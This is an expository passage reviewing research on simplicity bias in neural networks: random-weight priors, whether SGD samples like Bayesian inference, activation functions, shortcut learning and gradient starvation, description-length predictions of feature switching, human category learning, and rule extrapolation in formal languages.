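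*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference in strength matters. Earlier studies had shown that networks have a simplicity bias and generalize well, but researchers could not vary the bias much, so some other property of networks might have explained the good generalization.

They varied it in a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs. Each unit in a network applies a fixed curve, its *activation function*, to its total input. These units used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the random weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σw. When σw is small, the network is in an "ordered" regime, in which similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σw is large, the network is "chaotic", and small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs can give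 unrelated outputs.

Raising σw from 1 to 8 weakened the simplicity bias. At σw = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that the vast majority of random networks computed complex ones. At σw = 1, the bias nearly offset the greater number of complex functions, so the probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity.

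Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the σw = 8 network made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs. It usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the σw = 1 network usually learned a simpler one. On very complex targets, both did badly. Averaged over every possible target, neither would do better than an unbiased learner, so the σw = 1 network's stronger bias toward simple functions helps only because the targets of interest are simple.

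In another test, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner made the fewest errors when this cap equaled the target's complexity, and its errors grew steadily as the cap rose further. Raising the cap made little difference to the σw = 1 network because it rarely learned the more complex functions.

The researchers also predicted the results of training from Bayes' rule. They grouped functions by complexity and estimated the posterior probability of each group as

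P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the prior, the share of random networks with complexity K. The other factor is the likelihood, the chance that a function with error rate ε(K) gets all m training examples right. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs gets 64 training examples right with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. ε(K) is based on the five most accurate functions at each complexity, because the likelihood falls so quickly as the error rate rises that these functions account for most of the likelihood at that complexity.

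The prediction captured the main differences between the two networks across three targets and several training set sizes. Because the calculation involves no training, this agreement suggests that the σw = 8 network did not do worse merely because large initial weights made it harder to train. However, researchers must know the target to calculate ε(K), so the method is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them.

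The researchers could not calculate the likelihood for real images, but the pattern was similar. On handwritten digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10, networks with larger σw and more layers, which are further into the chaotic regime, made more errors on test images. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels made the digit task more complex and reduced the strongly biased network's advantage.

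### Does gradient descent sample at random?

Networks are trained by *gradient descent*, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. The stochastic version, SGD, uses a small batch of examples for each step. A bias in random weights explains what trained networks do only if it persists through this process.

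Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that SGD generally arrives at a function about as often as random sampling would if we kept only the weights that fit the training data. To test this, they trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They identified each learned function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) different functions. Drawing random weights that fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the random-sampling probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide.

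The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD misclassified 1.88% of test images on average, and the random-sampling estimate was 1.61%. The agreement also held, more loosely in some cases, for other versions of gradient descent and for networks that classified clothing photographs or film reviews.

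Some of this agreement is less surprising than it looks, because both methods label almost every image correctly and the functions differ only in which few images they get wrong. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so they could estimate the probability of several errors by multiplying their individual probabilities. The agreement therefore seems to show mostly that the two methods tend to get the same images wrong at similar rates.

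The agreement between random sampling and gradient descent became much weaker when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under gradient descent. Changing the training settings had smaller effects. With one popular optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

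Other researchers have avoided the infinite-width approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights and kept only networks that made no training errors. A random yes-or-no function fits n examples with probability 1 in 2^n, so this method is practical only for small training sets. They used at most 32 examples. The networks they kept generalized worse than networks trained with SGD. A later study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues used far more data, and its results favoured random sampling.

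In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggest that training set size explains the conflict. They studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and used a counting method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of their three networks.

| Images | Training examples | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
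|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap between random sampling and gradient descent, measured in percentage points, generally shrinks as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent supplies an essential part of the bias when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. On digits, however, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the two methods had not clearly converged.

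Another objection is that random draws have no order, whereas gradient descent passes through a series of functions and usually stops soon after one fits the data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks trained with SGD started with a linear function and moved on to more complex ones. If two rules fit the data and take up equal volumes of weight space, random sampling will produce them equally often. Gradient descent may arrive at the same one nearly every time because that rule starts reducing the error sooner.

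Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that the probabilities of functions that fit the data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that a function that occupies vastly more of weight space should also be reachable from more starting points. This argument is persuasive when comparing a simple function with a very complex one. It is much weaker for two simple rules with similar volumes, where a modest difference in learning speed could determine which one the network learns.

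### The part played by activation functions

The results of the σw experiments depended on the tanh activation function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that changing σw barely altered the bias in networks that used ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the other networks discussed so far used ReLU.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many architectures random weights and ran each one on a grid of points. They scored each resulting function by how well it compressed and how rapidly it varied across the grid. Nearly all the random ReLU networks were simple on these measures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, deeper networks and larger weights gave much more complex functions. Layer normalization (which rescales the values inside a layer) and residual connections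 (which let values skip past a layer) shifted the bias towards simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, shifted it towards complexity.

They also tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with random weights and different activation functions. They gave each version one random token (a word or part of a word) and had it generate 100 more. They repeated this 1,000 times per version. The standard activation function produced fairly simple sequences. ReLU produced simpler ones, and tanh and sine produced more complex ones.

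In these experiments, "simple" means something closer to "slowly varying" than to "computable by a short program". In one task, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number and report whether the remainder was small. This rule takes one line of code, but the answer changes rapidly as the inputs change. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly on all three versions of the task, but they generalized only on the one where the answer changed most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions, suitably scaled, solved all three.

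Matching the activation function to the task might therefore work best. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues did this automatically. They represented an activation function as connected straight segments with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on validation data not used in the inner loop.

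For image classification, learned activations improved little on ReLU, and when the search started from ReLU it ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. When the network instead had to output the class of the same images as a single number, a regression task, learned activations were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, learned activations closed the gap. On one modular addition task, the network learned about ten times faster with them.

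Teney, Jiang and colleagues also used images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with both halves predicting the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. An activation function tuned for the photographs made the networks rely on them more, with the same ambiguous training images. But the researchers had tuned that function on distinguishing inputs, validation images where only the photograph predicted the label, so the choice of architecture carried information about the intended rule. The shift was also incomplete, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature.

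Simplicity bias therefore seems to be a property of popular designs rather than of neural networks in general. Researchers arrived at those designs partly by keeping what worked on images.

### Choosing between two simple rules

Sampling random weights shows that common architectures have a strong bias before training. Predicting which of two simple rules a large trained model will follow is much harder, partly because of how these experiments define a function. The digit experiment counted two rules as one function if they gave the same labels on the 100 test images, which were ordinary held-out images, not images chosen to tell such rules apart. The experiments with 128 inputs avoid this problem by listing every input, which is impossible for photographs or text.

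If researchers added inputs on which the rules disagree to the test set, the sampling claim would predict how often training should end at each rule. They could check this by training many copies of a network, but Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues note that doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of runs needed. They trained some of their small networks a million times, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

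The complexity bound alone doesn't show which rule takes up more of weight space, because it gives only an upper limit on how common each function can be. If the rival rules have complexity scores of 30 and 35, the rule with the higher score may still take up more of the space. Rules that fit the same data and that people find plausible may often have scores this close.

Random weights may also be a poor guide to a pretrained language model, since fine-tuning does not start from them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Teney, Jiang and colleagues randomly altered the weights of trained networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. On a set of electricity data, altering their most accurate network produced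 much more complex functions than altering a ReLU network. The same method might be useful for pretrained models, although a complexity score alone would not identify which rule an altered model follows.

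## Classifiers trained on data where two features predict the label

To find out which of two rules a network learns, researchers can train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, on data that fits both rules. They choose two features, such as an object's colour and shape, and arrange the training examples so that either one alone predicts the label. They then test the classifier on inputs where the two features predict different labels, and its answers show which feature it uses.

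In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images of a simple figure on a black background. The figure's colour, size, shape and orientation each took one of three values. In the training images these properties always changed together, so a network could get every label right by using any one of them. In the test images they varied independently. A network that used only colour would score 100% when the researchers labelled the test images by colour, and 33.3%, the chance level, when they labelled them by any other property.

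The researchers trained three architectures ten times each, starting from different random weights, and all three relied on colour far more than on any other feature. Two of the architectures performed at chance on the other features. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. To explain the ranking, the researchers looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each feature by itself with under 1% training error.

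| Property | Weights needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| colour | 1,200 |
| size | 4,600 |
| shape | 17,600 |
| orientation | more than 273,000 |

Ranking the four properties from simplest to most complex gives the same order as ranking them by preference. This is good evidence that classifiers favor the simplest property, but weaker evidence that complexity predicts the whole ranking, because two random orderings of four items match one time in 24, and the order of the last three comes from ResNet20 alone.

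Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that relied on one property, moved their weights a random distance and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had relied on colour did so again after retraining, even when the moves were large, while the others shifted towards colour. This fits the idea that simple functions take up more of weight space. By this measure, however, shape ranked ahead of size.

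When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so they had probably also learned a cue that nobody had labelled. This design cannot identify a rule that nobody thought to test.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

A *shortcut feature* is an easily used feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is an influential demonstration of how far networks can rely on one. It counts a feature as simpler if a boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. If all positive examples have values above 0 and all negative ones have values below 0, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

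The researchers trained networks on examples with one single-cut feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled its values among the test examples to break its connection with the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together did not change it. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. Networks trained without the single-cut feature reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the harder features.

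Four standard architectures likewise used only the digit when trained on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Yet one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicle could be used to predict the label.

The networks relied on the easy feature even in another data set, where it predicted the label only 95% of the time and each of the harder features was always right. They got about 95% of test examples right, but their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%. They had apparently memorized most of the exceptions instead of using a harder feature. In terms of description length, this is a short rule with a list of exceptions. Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

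Later work made this picture less extreme and more precise. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial data because "feature" had no rigorous general definition. The paper defines the term for networks with one hidden layer and shows that these networks have the bias. Other researchers asked what makes a feature easy, and whether a network that relies on one feature has failed to learn the other.

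### Availability and predictiveness

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that earlier work had often conflated. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the right label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They gave each example two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a shortcut, and set the share of examples in which each number's sign matched the label. They then mixed both numbers into a list of 100 input values and varied availability by multiplying the shortcut's contribution. Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both features, so they measured

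shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − an ideal classifier's reliance on it

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times stronger in the input, networks still relied on it too much. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the stronger feature. Linear networks had little of this bias, but one hidden layer with ReLU or tanh activations was enough to produce it.

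They also derive a trade-off for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on that feature. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the other. The approximations make this a rough guide, but a little extra availability might be enough to offset a five-point disadvantage in accuracy.

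Another of their experiments used images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. A standard image classifier relied more on the colour of whichever figure was larger, even when that colour predicted the label less accurately. The rules "go by the circle's colour" and "go by the square's colour" are equally long in English and would be about equally long as programs, so availability can't be the same as description length in an ordinary language. Prequential code length would probably be shorter for the larger figure's colour, but only because it already includes whatever makes that figure easy to learn from.

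*Sometimes less is more* lists several other definitions of a simple feature, such as a feature that varies slowly, one that a small model can learn, or one that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network. It suggests that these definitions mostly agree outside specially constructed cases. The circle and square appear to be an exception.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure a feature's availability in realistic data, where researchers cannot set it by hand. The neural tangent kernel describes how a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another. Researchers can use it to calculate which patterns of labels the network learns fastest. A feature is more available if the labels it predicts are closer to those patterns. Hermann and colleagues instead altered photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Enlarging the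 bird or removing the background's colour made classifiers more accurate on birds in the wrong setting.

### How learning one feature removes the pressure to learn another

A difference in learning speed can become a lasting preference because a network learns from its errors. Suppose that labels are +1 or −1, an easy feature equals 3 times the label and a hard feature equals the label itself. A linear model gives them weights w1 and w2, both starting at 0. It assigns the correct label the probability

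p = 1 / (1 + e^−m), where m = 3w1 + w2

With the usual training loss, −log p, each step of gradient descent increases w1 in proportion to 3(1 − p) and w2 in proportion to 1 − p. So w1 is always three times w2, and the easy feature contributes nine-tenths of m. When p reaches 0.99, m is about 4.6, with 4.14 from the easy feature and 0.46 from the hard one. By then 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights have almost stopped growing. Without the easy feature, w2 would have to be ten times as large to reach the same confidence. On an input where the features disagree, this model gives the easy feature's label a probability of 97.5%.

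(Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks, but their features were sometimes wrong. The errors that remained could keep correcting the balance between the weights, whereas here no errors remain.)

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses a more general definition, in which feature A starves feature B if strengthening A lowers the trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features have unequal strengths and training on one affects the other.

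It also gives a small example with two classes of points on a plane, separated most naturally by a curve. After the classes were moved slightly apart, horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them. The network then ignored vertical position and learned a nearly straight boundary that ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

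The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming so confident based on the strong feature that no error remains from which to learn the weaker one. It would not help in the linear example above, because the two features are exact multiples of each other and the penalty would limit both weights in the same proportion. It can work only if the ratio between the features varies across the training examples.

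If the easy feature has exceptions, some pressure to learn the other one always remains. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with parity rules, which depend on whether the number of −1s in a chosen set of inputs is odd or even. The label always followed the parity of a larger set, while the parity of a smaller set, which is easier to learn, matched the label on a chosen share of examples. The networks saw fresh examples throughout training.

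The easier rule slowed the learning of the harder one. The delay was small until the agreement between the two rules passed a threshold, and then grew sharply. But even when the rules agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the harder one perfectly. It used largely separate groups of neurons for the two rules and kept the neurons for the easier one afterwards. This helps explain the earlier finding that retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data can greatly reduce its reliance on a shortcut. The harder feature is often already present in the network, and retraining lowers the weights attached to the easier one.

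The fresh examples probably matter. Shah and colleagues trained their networks on a fixed set of examples, so the networks could memorize the exceptions, which would eliminate the training error on them just as well as learning the better feature.

Networks don't always learn the easy feature first. Qiu and colleagues also tested "staircase" rules, in which learning a simple part helps the network learn the next, and found that networks learned the easy and hard rules at the same time. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network's early mistakes identify the examples on which the shortcut fails. These methods can fail completely when the periods in which the network learns the two rules overlap.

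If the first rule a model learns blocks the second, teaching the intended rule first should prevent the other rule from blocking it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by controlling how often a texture matched the label early in training. In a task with artificial shapes, a small network trained normally correctly classified by shape 5.6% of images whose shape and texture conflicted, compared with 81.2% for a network whose training began with random textures.

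The benefit disappeared on photographs. Networks first trained on images with uninformative textures got 30.5% of conflicting images right and chose the texture's label on 6.8%. After a single pass through images with highly predictive textures, they got 4.7% right and chose the texture's label on 82.7%. After 48 passes, they chose the texture's label every time. Park and colleagues conclude that early training delays reliance on a shortcut but does not prevent it.

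This result seems to be weaker evidence against the order-of-learning account than it first appears. The account predicts that a network will keep its first rule only if that rule already fits the later data well, as it apparently did with the artificial shapes. A network that recognizes the objects in fewer than a third of the conflicting photographs probably still makes many errors, which it can remove by using texture.

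### How the choice changes with the amount of data

Marty and colleagues used minimum description length to derive a crossover formula that depends on predictivity, ease of learning and the number of exceptions. They tested it on small images of handwritten digits, which a network had to label as "five or more" or "less than five". The images came from two sources and contained up to three kinds of information.

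The digit's shape indicated the label directly. Its colour also indicated the label, but red meant "five or more" in one source and "less than five" in the other. A watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge, came from a set of patterns used in only one source. A network that had memorized the patterns could therefore identify the source and then read the label from the colour.

| Rule | Accuracy in the colour-to-digit test | Accuracy in the digit-to-watermark test |
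|---|---|---|
| colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| digit shape | 100% | 85% |
| watermark and colour | no watermark | 100% |

In the colour-to-digit test, three-quarters of the images came from the same source, so colour alone was right 75% of the time. In the digit-to-watermark test, the sources were equally common, so colour alone didn't help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits. After that, the digit's shape no longer predicted the label perfectly, but the watermark rule still did, though using it required memorizing 100 patterns.

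To predict when a network would switch rules, they estimated each rule's length by prequential coding on isolated features, and how many bits per label it would take to encode the labels of the ordinary images using that rule. They also included half-learned versions of each rule. For instance, a network that has seen few digits may recognize only crude shapes, so its rule is shorter but each label takes more bits to encode. For each training set size, they predicted that the network would learn the candidate with the lowest total length, counting both the rule and the encoded labels.

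They also trained ordinary networks from scratch, this time on the mixed images, using training sets of many sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. The switching point was the training set size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

The networks changed features as the formula predicts. In one test, they relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In the other, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes, and with still more images the networks relied on the watermark instead. The researchers repeated the tests with different levels of noise and between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per source. The networks needed fewer images to switch when the feature they had been using was made less accurate, and more images when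 watermark patterns were added.

Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, since every prediction could be off by the same factor. This is among the most direct evidence that description length can predict which feature a network will use.

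### Why more data can make a classifier less robust

Of the three features, only the digit would still predict the label on images from a new source, so it is the robust feature. Suppose all three rules fit the same images and have lengths invented for this example.

| Rule | Length in bits | Accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour alone | 10 | 75% | 0.811 |
| digit shape | 300 | 85% | 0.610 |
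| watermark and colour | 3,000 | 100% | 0 |

If we ignore rules that combine colour with the digit's shape, the colour rule gives the shortest total up to about 1,440 images, the digit rule from there to about 4,430, and the watermark rule beyond that. A learner trained on more images than that becomes more accurate on new images from the same two sources, but it may fail on a third source whose watermarks were not in its training data.

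This window can also be empty. If there were fewer watermark patterns and the watermark rule took only 600 bits, it would overtake the colour rule at about 730 images, before the digit rule became worthwhile. The learner would then never choose the digit rule, however much data it got from these sources. Limiting the data therefore preserves the robust feature only if the unreliable alternative is complicated enough.

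The result is limited evidence about ambiguous data in general. The features differ in how accurately they predict the label, so the data are only nearly underdetermined, and Marty and colleagues do not test strict underdetermination. Because their candidate rules rely on separate features, the theory predicts a sudden switch between rules, but the trained networks switched gradually and probably mixed features near the switching point. They also used only one small, fully connected architecture, because estimating each description length requires training many networks from scratch.

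Other architectures may need more training before the formula applies. *Sometimes less is more* compares fully connected networks with small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parity rules over a hidden half of the inputs. On an 18-bit task, a Transformer given 10,000 training steps reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50.1% with 80,000. With 80,000, it also did no better than chance on its training examples, so the larger set slowed learning rather than leading it to a different rule. When training steps increased in proportion to the data, the Transformer reached 100% on the 80,000 examples.

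The same study gave networks five easy features that each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time and one hard feature that always did. With 8,000 examples, both fully connected networks and Transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the hard feature once it involved ten or more bits (14 or more when the easy features were simplest). Training on fresh examples at every step helped the fully connected networks but often made the Transformers worse. The rule a network learns can therefore depend on the amount of training as well as on the available rules and the data.

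### The same order in people

People also tend to learn a simple rule first and its exceptions later. *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 87 people with small neural networks on the same task. Participants sorted cartoon bees into "good" and "bad" by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Each feature had two values, making eight different bees. Participants could do better than chance by using a single feature, but they needed a more complicated rule to sort every bee correctly. They saw all eight bees 48 times, with feedback.

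The researchers measured a rule's complexity by its *sensitivity*, the number of features that would change the answer if altered, averaged over the bees. "Good if the wings are short" has a sensitivity of 1. "Go by the wings, but reverse the answer for striped bees with six legs" has a sensitivity of 2, because the wings always matter and the other two features each matter half the time. Someone guessing at random can look like someone following a very complicated rule, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices to tell the two apart.

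Sensitivity rose during training in both people and networks, and both were quicker to learn the bees that fitted the one-feature rules. The early rule also seemed to affect what people did later. In a test with one feature hidden, they tended to rely on the features they had relied on while learning. But this finding comes from only 20 people, and the early rule may not be the cause, since someone who notices wings more easily would rely on them at both stages.

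In a larger study, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of examples can help learners get past the simple rule. They taught 207 people to classify eight cartoon bugs, six of which followed a one-feature rule. Everyone saw each bug equally often overall, but the two exceptions became more common during training for some people and rarer for others. For each participant, the researchers also trained a network on the same sequence of examples. The table shows which rule best described the learners' answers in a final test without feedback.

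| Exceptions during training | People: full rule | People: simple rule only | Networks: full rule | Networks: simple rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| increasingly common | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| evenly spread | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| increasingly rare | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

When the exceptions were evenly spread, people were much more likely to move to the full rule from the simple rule than from any other strategy, so learning the simple rule first was often a step towards the full one. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that the network's internal representation shrinks to the feature it needs for the simple rule, and that gradually increasing the exceptions helps the network recover the other features.

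Memory may explain part of the effect, because the test came straight after the last block of training, where exceptions were either very common or absent. But memory alone doesn't obviously explain why people who had first practised a simple related task benefited more from the gradual increase.

The networks resemble people also partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match average human accuracy. But they used the same settings for all three training orders, so the differences between the orders are more informative than the overall match.

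### Rules and exemplars

The experiments so far test which feature a learner uses, but a learner may also use more features than it needs. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) separates these two questions with an experimental design from psychology. A *rule-based* learner uses the fewest features that explain the categories. An *exemplar-based* learner compares a new object with remembered examples on every feature.

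Suppose that a learner sees objects called "dax" and "fep", and must then name a green circle.

| Condition | Dax | Fep | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | either | either |
| zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond | dax | dax |
| partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | dax | either |

Scimeca and colleagues used a cue-conflict design, which measures a preference for one feature over another. People usually go by shape, so they would call the green circle a fep. The design doesn't show whether they follow a rule or compare examples.

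Partial exposure distinguishes rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones. Feps now come in both shapes, so a rule-based learner treats shape as irrelevant and classifies by colour. To an exemplar-based learner, the green circle is as similar to the purple circle as it is to the green diamond. The researchers therefore measure exemplar bias as zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy, using the zero-shot condition to confirm that the learner can use colour at all.

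Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard networks were biased toward some features over others and generalized from exemplars, in tests with points on a plane, text and images. Under partial exposure, the networks' answers depended on shape even though colour alone explains every label. If a simple rule is one that uses few features, this counts against a general bias toward simplicity.

It also seems to conflict with the finding that some networks ignored 249 useful features. Those features were much harder to learn than the one the networks used, which may be why they had no influence. A network is less likely to rely on just one feature when two are about equally easy to learn.

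People usually extend the categories by rule in this example, but psychologists have observed both kinds of generalization, and neither is always better. A learner that applies one rule everywhere handles new combinations of familiar features well but can misclassify rare cases that need separate treatment.

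## Sequence models trained on ambiguous grammars

A *formal language* is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as the set ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. Experiments with formal languages are less likely to miss the rule a network is using than experiments with photographs, which can contain cues that nobody has labelled. Researchers who generate the strings know the probability of each one, so they can calculate the best score any model could reach. They can also write each candidate rule as a grammar or a short program and measure its length.

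### Prompts that break one of two rules

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) describes this language with two rules. The equal-number rule requires as many a's as b's, and the a's-first rule requires every a to come before every b. The prompt bbaab breaks the a's-first rule whatever follows, but adding one a would satisfy the equal-number rule. The paper defines *rule extrapolation* as following the rule that can still be satisfied when the other is broken. No training string begins with b, so the training data don't determine the right continuation.

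The networks trained on all 128 valid strings of up to 256 letters included Transformers, which can look back at every earlier letter, and LSTMs and Mamba models, which read one letter at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Each network was then tested on all 256 prompts of eight letters. Only five of these prompts can begin a valid string, and all three architectures completed those five perfectly.

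On the other 251 prompts, transformers ended with equal numbers of a's and b's 65.7% of the time, averaged over five runs, compared with 37.6% for LSTMs and 29.6% for Mamba. A model that always stopped immediately would score 27.5%, only slightly below Mamba, because 69 of these prompts already contain four a's and four b's. This is a harder baseline to beat than picking letters at random, which would score 15.4%.

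No architecture was best on every language. The table shows how often each one kept to the rule that the prompt had left intact.

| Language | Rule left intact | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any mix with an even number of a's | even number of a's | 44.5% | 86.2% | 59.1% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | even number of a's | 6.7% | 100% | 95.9% |
| a's, then equally many b's | equal numbers | 65.7% | 37.6% | 29.6% |
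| a's, b's and c's in equal runs | equal numbers | 18.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| nested brackets and parentheses | brackets pair and nest | 98.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| paired brackets and parentheses | brackets pair | 98.0% | 100% | 68.4% |

The Transformers' low scores in the first two rows are weak evidence about extrapolation, because they also did badly on valid prompts and had apparently never learned to track whether a number is even. The ranking also depends on how the researchers chose each next symbol. These figures come from always taking the most likely one. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled from the model's probabilities, LSTMs seemed to do best overall.

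They also recorded the probability that one Transformer gave to every eight-letter string as it trained. The probability was spread fairly evenly at first, then moved to strings that obey the a's-first rule, and finally settled on aaaabbbb, the only string that obeys both rules. They attribute this order to simplicity. Checking that the a's come first only requires remembering whether a b has appeared, while the equal-number rule requires counting.

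But the a's-first rule also fits the data better. Nine of the 256 strings obey it, while 70 obey the equal-number rule. A model that spread its probability evenly over the nine would need 3.2 bits to encode aaaabbbb, compared with 6.1 bits for one that spread it evenly over the 70. A learner that minimized description length and one that optimized only for fit would both probably start with the a's-first rule, so this experiment cannot distinguish them.

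Mészáros and colleagues adapt Solomonoff's prior to explain extrapolation, giving more weight to candidate models that have shorter programs and that better predict the training strings. The preference for short programs matters here however much data there is, because two models can agree on every valid string and still differ on an invalid one such as bbaab.

An online proposal, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, suggests a way to approximate these weights. Researchers would sample programs that complete every valid prompt correctly, weight each by 2^−length, and compare their answers on invalid prompts with a Transformer's. The proposal contains no results, but we can work out one case by hand. A one-line program can subtract the number of b's from the number of a's and print that many b's, or nothing if the result is negative. This program completes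 every valid prompt correctly. It also makes the numbers of a's and b's equal on 158 of the 251 invalid prompts (62.9%), which are the ones with at least as many a's as b's. It fails on bbaab because it never prints an a.

That figure is close to the Transformers' 65.7%, although their runs varied widely and the match may be a coincidence. A program that could also supply missing a's would be longer, so a preference for short programs may not favour full rule extrapolation.

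### The first auxiliary or the main one

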